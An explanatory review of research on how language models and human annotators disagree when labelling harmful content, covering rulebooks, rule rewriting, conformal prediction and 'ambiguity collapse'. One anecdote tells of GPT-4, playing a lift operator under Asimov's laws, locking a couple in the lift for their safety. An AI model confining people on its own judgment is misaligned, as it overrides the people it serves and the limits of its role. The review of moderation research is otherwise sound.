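Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people who had the same rulebooks, using 392 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When judging whether a request showed intent to commit a non-violent crime, three people did not all agree on 30.1% of requests, compared with 8.4% for three models. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (2.3% for people and 1.4% for models) and harassment (4.3% and 3.8%). The difference for harassment amounts to about two requests.

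A single misreading may explain most of the gap for non-violent crime. The rulebook lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases, and the human disagreement rate of 301 per 1,000 amounts to about 118 requests, so reminding the annotators about piracy might have removed much of the disagreement. Berlin and Swanda answer that rulebooks change often and that retraining people after every change costs too much, whereas a model reads the current version each time.

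### What the weighted rates hide

Berlin and Swanda weighted their WildChat results to match real traffic, where harm is rare. The 200 conversations suspected of harassment make up a sixth of the sample but get 0.88 percent of the weight. Each disagreement about one of them therefore adds about 0.04 to the disagreement rate per 1,000 conversations, while each disagreement about a presumed harmless conversation adds about 1.

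The rate of 1.0 for GPT-5.4 and Opus under the rulebook could thus come from disagreement on one of the 1,000 presumed harmless conversations or on about 23 of the 200 suspected ones. The margin of error, 0.4 either way, fits only the second explanation, because a rate that depended on a single conversation would have a much wider margin. The two models therefore probably still disagreed about harassing intent in roughly 11 percent of the suspected conversations.

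With the paragraph definition, the weighted rate was 24.1 disagreements per 1,000 conversations. Disagreement about all 200 suspected conversations would account for only 8.8 of these, so at least 15 must have come from conversations that Cisco's system had classified as harmless. The rulebook's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and abuse aimed at the chatbot itself, would have settled many of them. This is useful to a company whose customers switch off a filter that blocks too many ordinary conversations. But readers can't tell from the weighted rate whether the models became more consistent on suspected harassment, where most borderline cases probably are.

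The study also didn't measure how often each model agrees with itself, because each model labelled each conversation only once with each definition. Berlin and Swanda argue that a model can't disagree with itself more often than with other models, but this limit holds only for the average of two models' self-disagreement rates, not for each model individually. They acknowledge that a model given the same rulebook can change its label on a borderline case between runs.

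Independent researchers would have difficulty checking these results because Berlin and Swanda, who work for a vendor of AI security products, have not released the rulebooks, which contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. They also did not test which parts of a rulebook produced these results, so a much shorter document with the same exclusions might work almost as well.

### Disagreements that remained

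Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still disagreed 191 times under the rulebooks, counting both kinds of verdict. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most cases were genuinely ambiguous. The models had cited different provisions, all of them real. A human reviewer could reach a verdict only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

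In one such case, a user asked about botnets, which are networks of computers under one person's hidden control. He wanted to build one on his own machines "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. The rulebook accepts a plausible lawful purpose. Opus accepted this one, but the other five models judged that the user wanted help with cybercrime. In another case, a user asked how people smoke meth. The rulebook treats a similar question about pirating software as a request for information but doesn't settle whether the same applies to a more dangerous activity.

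Models that read the same instruction about doubtful cases still applied different levels of suspicion, although the instruction was meant to settle such disputes. Berlin and Swanda leave finding wording that would fix a common level to future work. The difficulty is that "unambiguously present" has borderline cases of its own. It can be unclear whether a case is borderline at all, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

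Other disputes arise simply because the rules leave something out. The hate speech rulebook covers the glorification of hate but not the denial of genocide, and only one of four annotators flagged a request for an article arguing that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was grossly inflated. One more ruling could close that gap. A ruling on the botnet request would settle that request too, but it might not settle a similar request with a slightly better excuse.

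### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

Rewording even a very short rule may make verdicts more consistent. In an example that He and colleagues use to show the need for this, GPT-4 plays a lift operator that must obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. After learning of a lockdown and a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift for their safety. It later let them out under the same rule, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good.

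He et al. took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude and turned each into a rule about what a response must do. Five open models then judged whether responses from WildChat complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the responses.

The researchers tried two remedies, both inspired by law. In the first, they left the rule unchanged and told every model how to interpret it. They wrote twelve instructions for this, based on the principles judges use to read statutes. A "narrow" instruction, for example, tells the model to follow the literal text, while a "broad" one tells it to follow the rule's purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules the models had disagreed on most, using 5,000 WildChat conversations.

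Entropy was highest or nearly highest for all five rules when there was no instruction, so a shared method of interpretation usually helped. Many of the instructions worked for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few worked for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit. Allowing fewer interpretations can also increase disagreement, contrary to what He and colleagues argue, if the interpretations removed mostly agreed with each other.

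Their other remedy rewrites the rule. The goal is the set of rules *C* that minimises

max *D*(*s*, *C*) + λΩ(*C*)

where *D*(*s*, *C*) is the entropy of a panel's verdicts on scenario *s*, the maximum is taken over all scenarios, and Ω(*C*) is a penalty for undesirable features, such as straying too far from the original wording. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The experiments used a simpler version that minimises average entropy over a small set of difficult scenarios.

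The panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each scenario once with each of twelve instructions. The researchers gave a smaller model three scenarios that had divided the panel, and it generated ten new wordings of the rule. They kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01. They also trained a rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding both agreement and closeness to the original text.

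He and colleagues then tested the revised rules on the 5,000 conversations, which they had not used in the rewriting. The table gives the best of the revisions that most of seven human reviewers considered close enough in meaning to the originals.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
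| Privacy, family and property | Respect them | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect it | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

A panel of twelve with a single dissenter has an entropy of 0.41. The revisions brought the panel close to unanimity on most conversations, but they probably didn't make the concepts any clearer. Three of the five revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Suppose a chatbot helps a user fix a spreadsheet. Its reply does not oppose torture, so a literal reader of the original rule might say it fails to comply, while a reader who looks to the rule's purpose would say torture is irrelevant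 here. Under the revised rule, both would say the reply complies. Since the test conversations were a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT, much of the improvement in agreement probably came from replies that had nothing to do with torture, and what counts as degrading treatment is as vague as before.

The change in duty also matters for replies about torture. A neutral summary of the arguments for torturing terrorists arguably breaks the original rule, which requires opposition, but not the revised one. For the two rules about humanity, the new wording seems no more precise than the old, and low entropy could mean the panel now agrees either that most replies comply or that most do not. He and colleagues accept that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the rule still means what its author intended.

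### The supplied definition and the model's own concept

A model has learned some notion of toxicity before anyone gives it a definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether a supplied definition can override that notion. Nine models labelled posts from datasets that each define toxic, hateful or offensive language differently. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), an article for general readers, the same researchers explain that a gaming platform might call "you are awful at this" toxic, but it is not hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

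Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Across all the prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8 percent of the errors they had made without this help. They corrected only 20.8 percent of the errors in which they had stated more than 90 percent confidence. An "error" here is an answer that differs from the dataset's label. As with *HateXplain*, some of those labels are probably wrong or disputable, and a model that keeps its answer in those cases may be right to do so.

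In a stricter test, the models received a definition from the wrong dataset. They under-flagged posts by 7 to 12 percentage points when given narrow definitions of hate speech and over-flagged them by 9 to 13 points when given broad definitions of toxicity, so the definition did affect their verdicts. But their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent whichever definition they had, so a developer who pastes in the wrong policy will get no warning from the confidence scores.

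One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy (82.6 percent) than the right ones (82.0 percent). Casanova and colleagues suggest that annotators' labels may sometimes fit another definition better than the one their dataset states. They also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences in difficulty between datasets.

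So a model's verdict depends on both the definition it is given and the concept it has already learned. These definitions were short, and most of the models were older or smaller than those in the Cisco study. The Cisco models may follow a text more closely. But Berlin and Swanda compared rulebooks with paragraphs and did not test rulebooks that contradict what the models have learned. Their models may have agreed partly because the rulings matched ideas they already shared.

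Different models can also apply the same written principle differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied short principles that a language model had extracted from records of which of two answers people preferred. Six models judged whether each principle applied to a pair of answers and, if so, which answer it favoured. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they chose the same answer about 73 percent of the time. A single model judging the same pair again repeated its choice 80.5 percent of the time.

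Different readings of the text account for a smaller part of the disagreement between models than Clifford and colleagues suggest when they call it substantial. Models disagreed with each other 27 percent of the time and with themselves 19.5 percent of the time. By the formula for two raters, only the 7.5-point difference comes from stable differences between models, so most of the disagreement would remain if a developer used a single model.

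Applying a whole list of principles adds another source of disagreement, because the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that received the full list with a simple majority vote over its principle-by-principle verdicts. These two methods also agreed only 73 percent of the time, rising to 78 percent after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles. The Cisco rulebooks avoid some of this problem, since a flowchart fixes how to combine the elements of harassment. The figures can't be compared directly, though, because choosing the better of two answers involves many close calls, while most WildChat conversations are plainly harmless.

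### Concepts that are hard to put into words

Some concepts may be hard to define in writing, however long the definition. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested this by having one model convey a concept to another. The first model follows a prompt to label a set of texts, for example to mark jokes that end with a surprise. The second receives the texts and labels, infers the rule and writes its own prompt. The first model then labels new texts twice, once with each prompt, and the researchers measure how much one set of labels reveals about the other.

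They repeated this for 1,270 criteria from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes, and fitted a curve to show how success grew with the models' ability. They set the threshold for success at the level the best models reached when conveying simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The models already reached this threshold on 321 criteria and were still improving on 884. On the remaining 65, they appeared to level off below it, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, did not reach it on any of them.

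Many of these 65 criteria, such as a community's in-jokes or a persona that an author keeps up across their work, depend on who the writer or audience is. Adding examples to the prompt hardly helped. People, however, agreed moderately or highly on 76 percent of the 37 criteria for which Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement.

None of the fields was content moderation, but judging reclaimed slurs also takes knowledge of who is speaking to whom, and a longer rulebook may not supply it. The evidence is indirect because the second model had to infer the rule from labelled examples. That is harder than following a rule a person has written out, so some of the 65 concepts may be easier to define than the test suggests.

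### Reading the policy or learning the boundary

Rulebooks are most convenient with models that read a policy each time they are used. Fitting a trained classifier to a new policy usually takes new labels and more training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with the text to judge, so a developer can change the boundary by editing the policy. The version in the Cisco study was much smaller than the frontier models but performed about as well on most comparisons. However, the model must process the whole rulebook for every conversation, and the verdict still depends on how it interprets the rules.

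Another approach uses a written policy to generate training examples on both sides of the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two small classifiers trained this way. The policy divides harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes harmful prompts and harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about fire investigation may both mention accelerants and pour patterns. A classifier that relies on those words can't tell the two apart, so training pushes it to use other evidence of intent.

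The finished collection has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17 percent are everyday requests. On seven public tests, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. The company says the classifier scored better overall than open models more than thirty times its size. After reviewing the remaining failures, the company attributed most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests, but outsiders would need to confirm this.

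Matched pairs address the tendency to judge text by its keywords, which GPT-5.4 Nano also showed when it flagged conversations. But the two prompts in a pair use similar words and can still differ greatly in how harmful they are. The generator writes one with harmful intent and the other with an innocent purpose, so both may be clear cases. The user who wanted to build an undetectable botnet for learning falls between them. A classifier trained on such pairs will still judge his request, but the pairs' labels don't determine what the verdict should be. Developers could add pairs that are closer in harmfulness, but someone would have to decide which prompt is harmful, and people would start to disagree about the labels.

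### Whether a rulebook removes vagueness or changes the concept

The history of the Cisco harassment rulebook suggests that changing a concept can make verdicts more consistent. The first version excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 26, or 65 percent, of the HarmBench requests that human annotators had labelled as harassment. Of these, 17 asked for fabricated and defamatory claims about named politicians, and 6, such as one about bullying a child, had generic targets. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

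These look like clear cases, although unanimity among only four annotators is limited evidence. A supervaluationist would therefore not accept the first rulebook as an admissible sharpening of "harassment", since it defined a narrower concept with the same name. Later rulings brought the rulebook closer to people's labels, but the revised version still missed 48 percent of the requests that people had labelled as harassment.

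A company can have good reasons for a narrower concept. Under the Cisco rulebook, a request to write a convincing bomb threat is not harassment, because it has no identifiable target, although two of four annotators flagged it. Such a threat might fit better in a separate category for violence. But anyone who relies on the labels needs to know about the change. A customer who reads that a chatbot produced almost no harassment may not realise that the word excludes cases most people would include.

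The narrower concept is still vague. A model must decide how many messages make an attack "sustained", whether "find other work" is "threatening", and when an element is "unambiguously" present. These questions are more specific than whether the manager harassed his colleague, so two raters are more likely to agree on them. But the rulebook could also make models agree on the wrong answer. If they all followed the first version, they passed requests that every annotator called harassment, and a measure of cross-model agreement would count each of those verdicts as a success.

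## What a system should return for a borderline case

Suppose someone posts "Refugees have ruined this street. Ship the lot of them home" on a platform that removes hateful posts but leaves up those that are only offensive. Sixty percent of the platform's users would call the post hateful, and the other 40 percent would call it offensive but not hateful. The platform's moderation system could handle the post in at least five ways.

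| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who bears the error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | The post and a rule or learned boundary | "Hateful" | The author if removal is wrong, refugees if leaving it up is wrong | Hides the split |
| Graded score | The same | 0.6 | The same people, once somebody sets a cutoff | Someone must choose the cutoff and check what the number means |
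| Forecast of the split | The post and a model trained on many people's verdicts | 60% "hateful", 40% "offensive" | Anyone whose views the forecast misrepresents | Many human verdicts per post |
| Set of acceptable verdicts | The post and a set of labelled posts for calibration | "Hateful" or "offensive" | Whoever must act on the set | Leaves the decision open |
| Referral | The post, its thread and a moderator | A delay, then one person's verdict | The author or refugees, during the delay and after a wrong verdict | Staff time |

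### A verdict, a score or a forecast

If 60 percent of users consider a post hateful and 40 percent consider it offensive, returning the majority's label, "hateful", contradicts 40 percent of them. Picking a label at random in proportion to the split would contradict 48 percent on average (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), and always returning "offensive" would contradict 60 percent, so following the majority causes the least disagreement. But the same people may be in the minority on every post about refugees, in which case the system would never return their answer on those posts.

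Following the majority also treats wrongly removing a post and wrongly keeping it as equally bad. If the platform counts objections to removal double, the 40 percent outweigh the 60 percent and the post should stay. A system that returns only "hateful" doesn't show that someone chose how to weigh the two mistakes.

A graded score lets the platform choose an intermediate response, such as attaching a warning. But very different opinions can produce the same score. On a scale from 0 to 4, a post averages 2.4 if 60 percent of people rate it 4 and 40 percent rate it 0, and also if 60 percent rate it 2 and 40 percent rate it 3. A warning might suit a post that everyone finds moderately hateful, but it would satisfy few people if opinion is polarised.

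A system can distinguish these posts by predicting the full split of human verdicts. Training on soft labels helps a model make this prediction, but checking it for a single post takes dozens or more human verdicts.

A forecast also depends on whose opinions it predicts. Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 to make that choice explicit. Their model learns to predict how individual annotators would label a new post. The user specifies who should sit on a jury, and the system selects annotators who fit and combines their predicted labels.

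Suppose that a third of the platform's users come from immigrant families, and that 90 percent of them and 45 percent of everyone else call the refugee post hateful. On average, 60 percent of a jury that mirrors the users would call it hateful. That share would be 67.5 percent if half the jurors came from immigrant families, and 45 percent if none did. Whoever chooses the jury has to defend its composition, which is easier to discuss than a boundary inside a classifier. But the jurors' verdicts are a model's predictions, which can be poor for a person who has labelled few posts.

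### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for returning a set of labels that contains the recorded label at a stated rate, called the coverage. For 90 percent coverage, a simple version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside 99 labelled posts that the model did not train on.
2. For each post, they compute a non-conformity score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded label. A high score means that the label fitted the model's output badly.
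3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new post, the system returns every label with a score of 0.65 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

If the model gives the refugee post 0.60 for "hateful", 0.38 for "offensive" and 0.02 for "normal", the system returns "hateful" and "offensive". If the model gives a death threat 0.97 for "hateful", the system returns only that label.

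The method works because the score of the new post's recorded label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, provided the post comes from the same source as the other 99. That score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the limit. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model will return larger sets.

For borderline cases, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the recorded labels are majority labels, a set containing only "hateful" counts as a success on the refugee post, even though it leaves out the verdict of the 40 percent who disagreed. Coverage is also averaged over all posts, so if 98 percent of them are clear, a system could reach 90 percent coverage while missing the recorded label on every borderline post. Developers can reduce both problems by calibrating on individual people's verdicts and checking coverage separately on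 posts that divide people.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, use non-conformity scores to compare models with individual annotators, without going on to build sets. With *m* possible labels, the score for an annotator who chose label *y* is:

(1/*m*) [(1 − *p*(*y*))² + Σ *p*(*y*′)²]

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's label, and the sum runs over the other labels. If there are only two labels and the model gives "hateful" 0.6, its score is 0.16 for an annotator who chose "hateful" and 0.36 for one who chose "offensive". If 60% of annotators chose "hateful" and 40% chose "offensive", its average score is 0.24. A model that gives "hateful" 0.95 has a worse average, 0.36, because its score is 0.90 for each annotator who chose "offensive".

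Lai and colleagues ran four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets of posts that people had rated for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability. They call a model's rating a ghost prediction if none of the post's annotators chose it. For the refugee post, "normal" would be a ghost prediction, but "hateful" and "offensive" would not. A ghost prediction is therefore better evidence of a mistake than a rating that only differs from the majority's.

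But the rate of ghost predictions depends heavily on panel size. In the offensiveness dataset, about 32 people rated each post and together used 92 percent of the available ratings on average, so even a random rating would be a ghost prediction only about 8 percent of the time. In the violence dataset, with about six people per post, the figure would be about 65 percent.

The models' uncertainty generally rose with annotators' disagreement, though this relationship was weaker in datasets with many ghost predictions. The larger models were less confident than the smaller ones overall, but more confident when they chose a rating that no annotator had given. A platform that sent people only the posts with low-confidence ratings would tend to miss these cases.

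Lai and colleagues also measured which annotators each model most resembled. Using models' ghost predictions on three of the datasets, they found that about 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were in the quarter of annotators closest to the model, compared with about 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They suspect a bias in the text all these models learned from. The evidence is thin, because the method reduces each model and each annotator to three numbers. When the researchers instead used the models' predictions on the posts these annotators had rated, the figure for the men ranged from 13 to 27 percent, depending on the model.

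### When people may choose more than one verdict

People can also give sets of verdicts. A user who must choose one label for the refugee post may pick "offensive" when she would also accept "hateful". Sixty percent of users choose "hateful". If 30 percent of the other 40 percent, who choose "offensive", would also accept "hateful", then 72 percent of users accept it (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3).

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the choice of a model to replace human raters. Developers usually pick the model whose verdicts best match people's when both are limited to one answer. Suppose that model A picks "hateful" for the refugee post on 60 percent of runs and never accepts a second label. Model B picks it on only 30 percent of runs but accepts it on 72 percent. A looks better because it reproduces the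 60–40 split. But if the platform removes posts that at least 70 percent of people accept as hateful, only B's answers lead to the same decision as people's.

The researchers tested models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine commercial models and reports that choosing a model by how well it matched single answers could give results up to 31 percent worse than choosing it by how well it matched sets of acceptable answers. When the task was to rate the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the bias by 28 percentage points.

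The main weakness is that the human raters in these datasets gave only one answer per item, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people would accept a second answer. They tried a range of rates, such as the 30 percent above. They could measure the rate for models, and for ratings of fluency it ranged from 10 to 53 percent. So models differ in how they choose when two answers seem acceptable, but how much this harms a real selection depends on how people choose.

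They advise adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or asking people for every answer they would accept. Developers who already have single answers can collect both a single answer and a set of acceptable answers for a small sample of cases. In the experiments, about 100 such pairs worked almost as well as having sets for every case. Where only single answers exist, using one form of KL divergence to compare the full split of human answers with the model's worked nearly as well as sets, as long as fewer than about 20 to 30 percent of people would accept a second answer.

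### Referring the post to a person

Referring the refugee post to a moderator helps because she can read the thread, consult colleagues and write down a reason that the poster can challenge. Referral doesn't by itself make the verdict less arbitrary, because she still has to give one, and if moderators split as users do, two of them will disagree 48 percent of the time.

Referral also takes a lot of moderators' time. If a platform gets a million posts a day, 2 percent are borderline and each takes two minutes to review, moderators need about 670 hours a day, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Seeing mostly borderline posts may also affect their judgment, since people tend to widen a concept when clear instances of it become rare.

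The platform could refer any post for which conformal prediction returns two labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another method, in which a model judges a post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts conflict, the post goes to the people who write the policy. One clarification from them could settle many similar posts. However, like running one prompt repeatedly, this method would miss posts that people disagree about but the model judges consistently.

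Lai and colleagues suggest choosing the reviewers too, by sending doubtful posts to those whose judgments the model is least likely to reproduce. That would bring in views the model lacks. But if the model already reflects the majority, it would judge clear posts by the majority's standard while the reviewers judged doubtful posts by a different one.

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model picks one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They accept that a model often has to choose, and that people and institutions also settle open questions. They worry that one model may answer an enormous number of requests, that its polished answers look final, and that users usually have no procedure for appealing its reading.

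They list nine risks, and the refugee post illustrates several of them. If the system removes the post and records only the label "hateful", the platform's staff lose a chance to discuss whether a call to expel a group is an attack on it. The power to decide moves from the staff, whom users can hold to account, to the model's developers. The record also makes a borderline post look like a clear one and presents a value judgment as a fact about the text.

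Other risks appear only when many people rely on such verdicts. If developers train new classifiers on the "hateful" label, those classifiers will learn the same reading, and it will become harder to change. If every platform uses similar models, users who think the post is merely offensive may find no platform that applies their standard. If different models use "hate speech" in different senses, people who rely on them may think they agree with each other when they don't.

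For this reason, Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise He and colleagues for rewriting rules until a panel of models agreed. Gur-Arieh's group reads the panel's disagreement as a sign that several moral positions are defensible, and says unanimity might be worse because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. The warning is fair for the refugee post, where a unanimous panel would hide the views of 40 percent of users. But models also change their verdicts because of randomness or a reordered question, and there is no reason to preserve that kind of disagreement.

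The evidence for these risks is mostly examples and analogies. One analogy is that removing some road markings can reduce accidents, because uncertain drivers pay more attention to one another. Nobody has shown that moderators respond to vague policies this way, and a moderator with hundreds of posts to review may just guess. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and call for studies that measure the harms.

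### Whether vagueness itself is useful

The argument depends on open terms being useful, but some of their usefulness may have little to do with vagueness. In *What Is the Value of Vagueness?*, Lanius (2021) examines nine arguments that vagueness is useful in ordinary conversation and rejects all of them. He argues that most fail because the benefit comes from another property that vague words happen to have.

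In one example, a witness says only that the man who stole an emperor's diamond was tall, and the emperor saves time by searching his 1,000 servants from the tallest down. "Tall" helps because height comes in degrees. A precise word for everyone over 170 cm would allow the same search. Similarly, someone who forgets the exact number of people an earthquake killed, 324,542, may say that it killed "many", but "more than 1,000" would save as much memory. The benefit here comes from generality, meaning that a word covers a wide range of cases.

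Lanius also argues that words adapt to new situations mainly because they can have several related meanings and their standards depend on context, so their adaptability doesn't show that vagueness is useful. Vague words don't save us the trouble of measuring either. A precise word requires measurement only near its boundary, and near a vague word's boundary, measuring wouldn't settle whether the word applies.

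The only use of vagueness that he accepts is strategic. Someone defending the refugee post could argue that removing it would force the platform to remove slightly milder posts too, and eventually all criticism of immigration policy. This sorites argument can persuade people because "hateful" has no sharp boundary at which to stop. That helps the speaker, but it doesn't give a platform a reason to keep its policy vague.

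Lanius therefore weakens part of the case against ambiguity collapse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the slogan "we are the 99%" unites people with different grievances because it gives little detail. Lanius would presumably attribute this effect to the slogan's generality. But he doesn't answer their argument about deliberation, which is not among the nine he considers and does depend on borderline cases. The refugee post leads people to discuss what counts as hate because the word doesn't clearly include or exclude it.

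### The case for deciding

One reply to Gur-Arieh and colleagues is that a platform has to act. The refugee post is either visible or hidden while staff deliberate, and leaving it up for a week has much the same effect as judging it inoffensive. If a moderation system returns a forecast or a set of verdicts, somebody must still decide what to do with the post. Such an output can be enough when the user makes the decision, as when a parent asks whether a film is suitable for a child.

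Treating like cases differently is also unfair. If two people post the refugee message on the same day, one moderator may remove the first post while another leaves the second up. The person whose post was removed has a legitimate complaint, even if either decision would have been defensible by itself. Different platforms may be justified in choosing different reasonable standards, but that doesn't justify one platform applying different standards to the same words.

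A fixed rule would prevent this, and if the platform publishes the rule, people can contest it. If the rule is that calling for the expulsion of people because they are refugees is hateful, a post's author can argue that it is too broad, and a refugee organisation can argue that it is too narrow. Neither can contest a cutoff inside a model in this way. This favours a published rule over deciding each post afresh, but it counts equally against a model that consistently returns "hateful" without giving its rule.

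A published rule can still settle a question too early. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that courts limit this risk by deciding only the dispute before them and leaving broader principles open. They suggest that a moderation system could compare a new post with past decisions. It might check whether the refugee post is closer to "Deport every Muslim", which the platform had removed, or "The council should house refugees elsewhere", which it had allowed. This would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but the answer would depend on which examples the platform had chosen.

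The platform can also record how close a case was, separately from its decision. It could remove the refugee post under the published rule and store the 60–40 forecast with the verdict. The author would learn that the case was close, and developers who later trained on the record would not mistake the case for a clear one. The 40 percent who disagreed would still be overruled, and the platform would have to pay for enough human verdicts to make the forecast credible. It would probably also receive more appeals, since authors in close cases would know that many people agreed with them.
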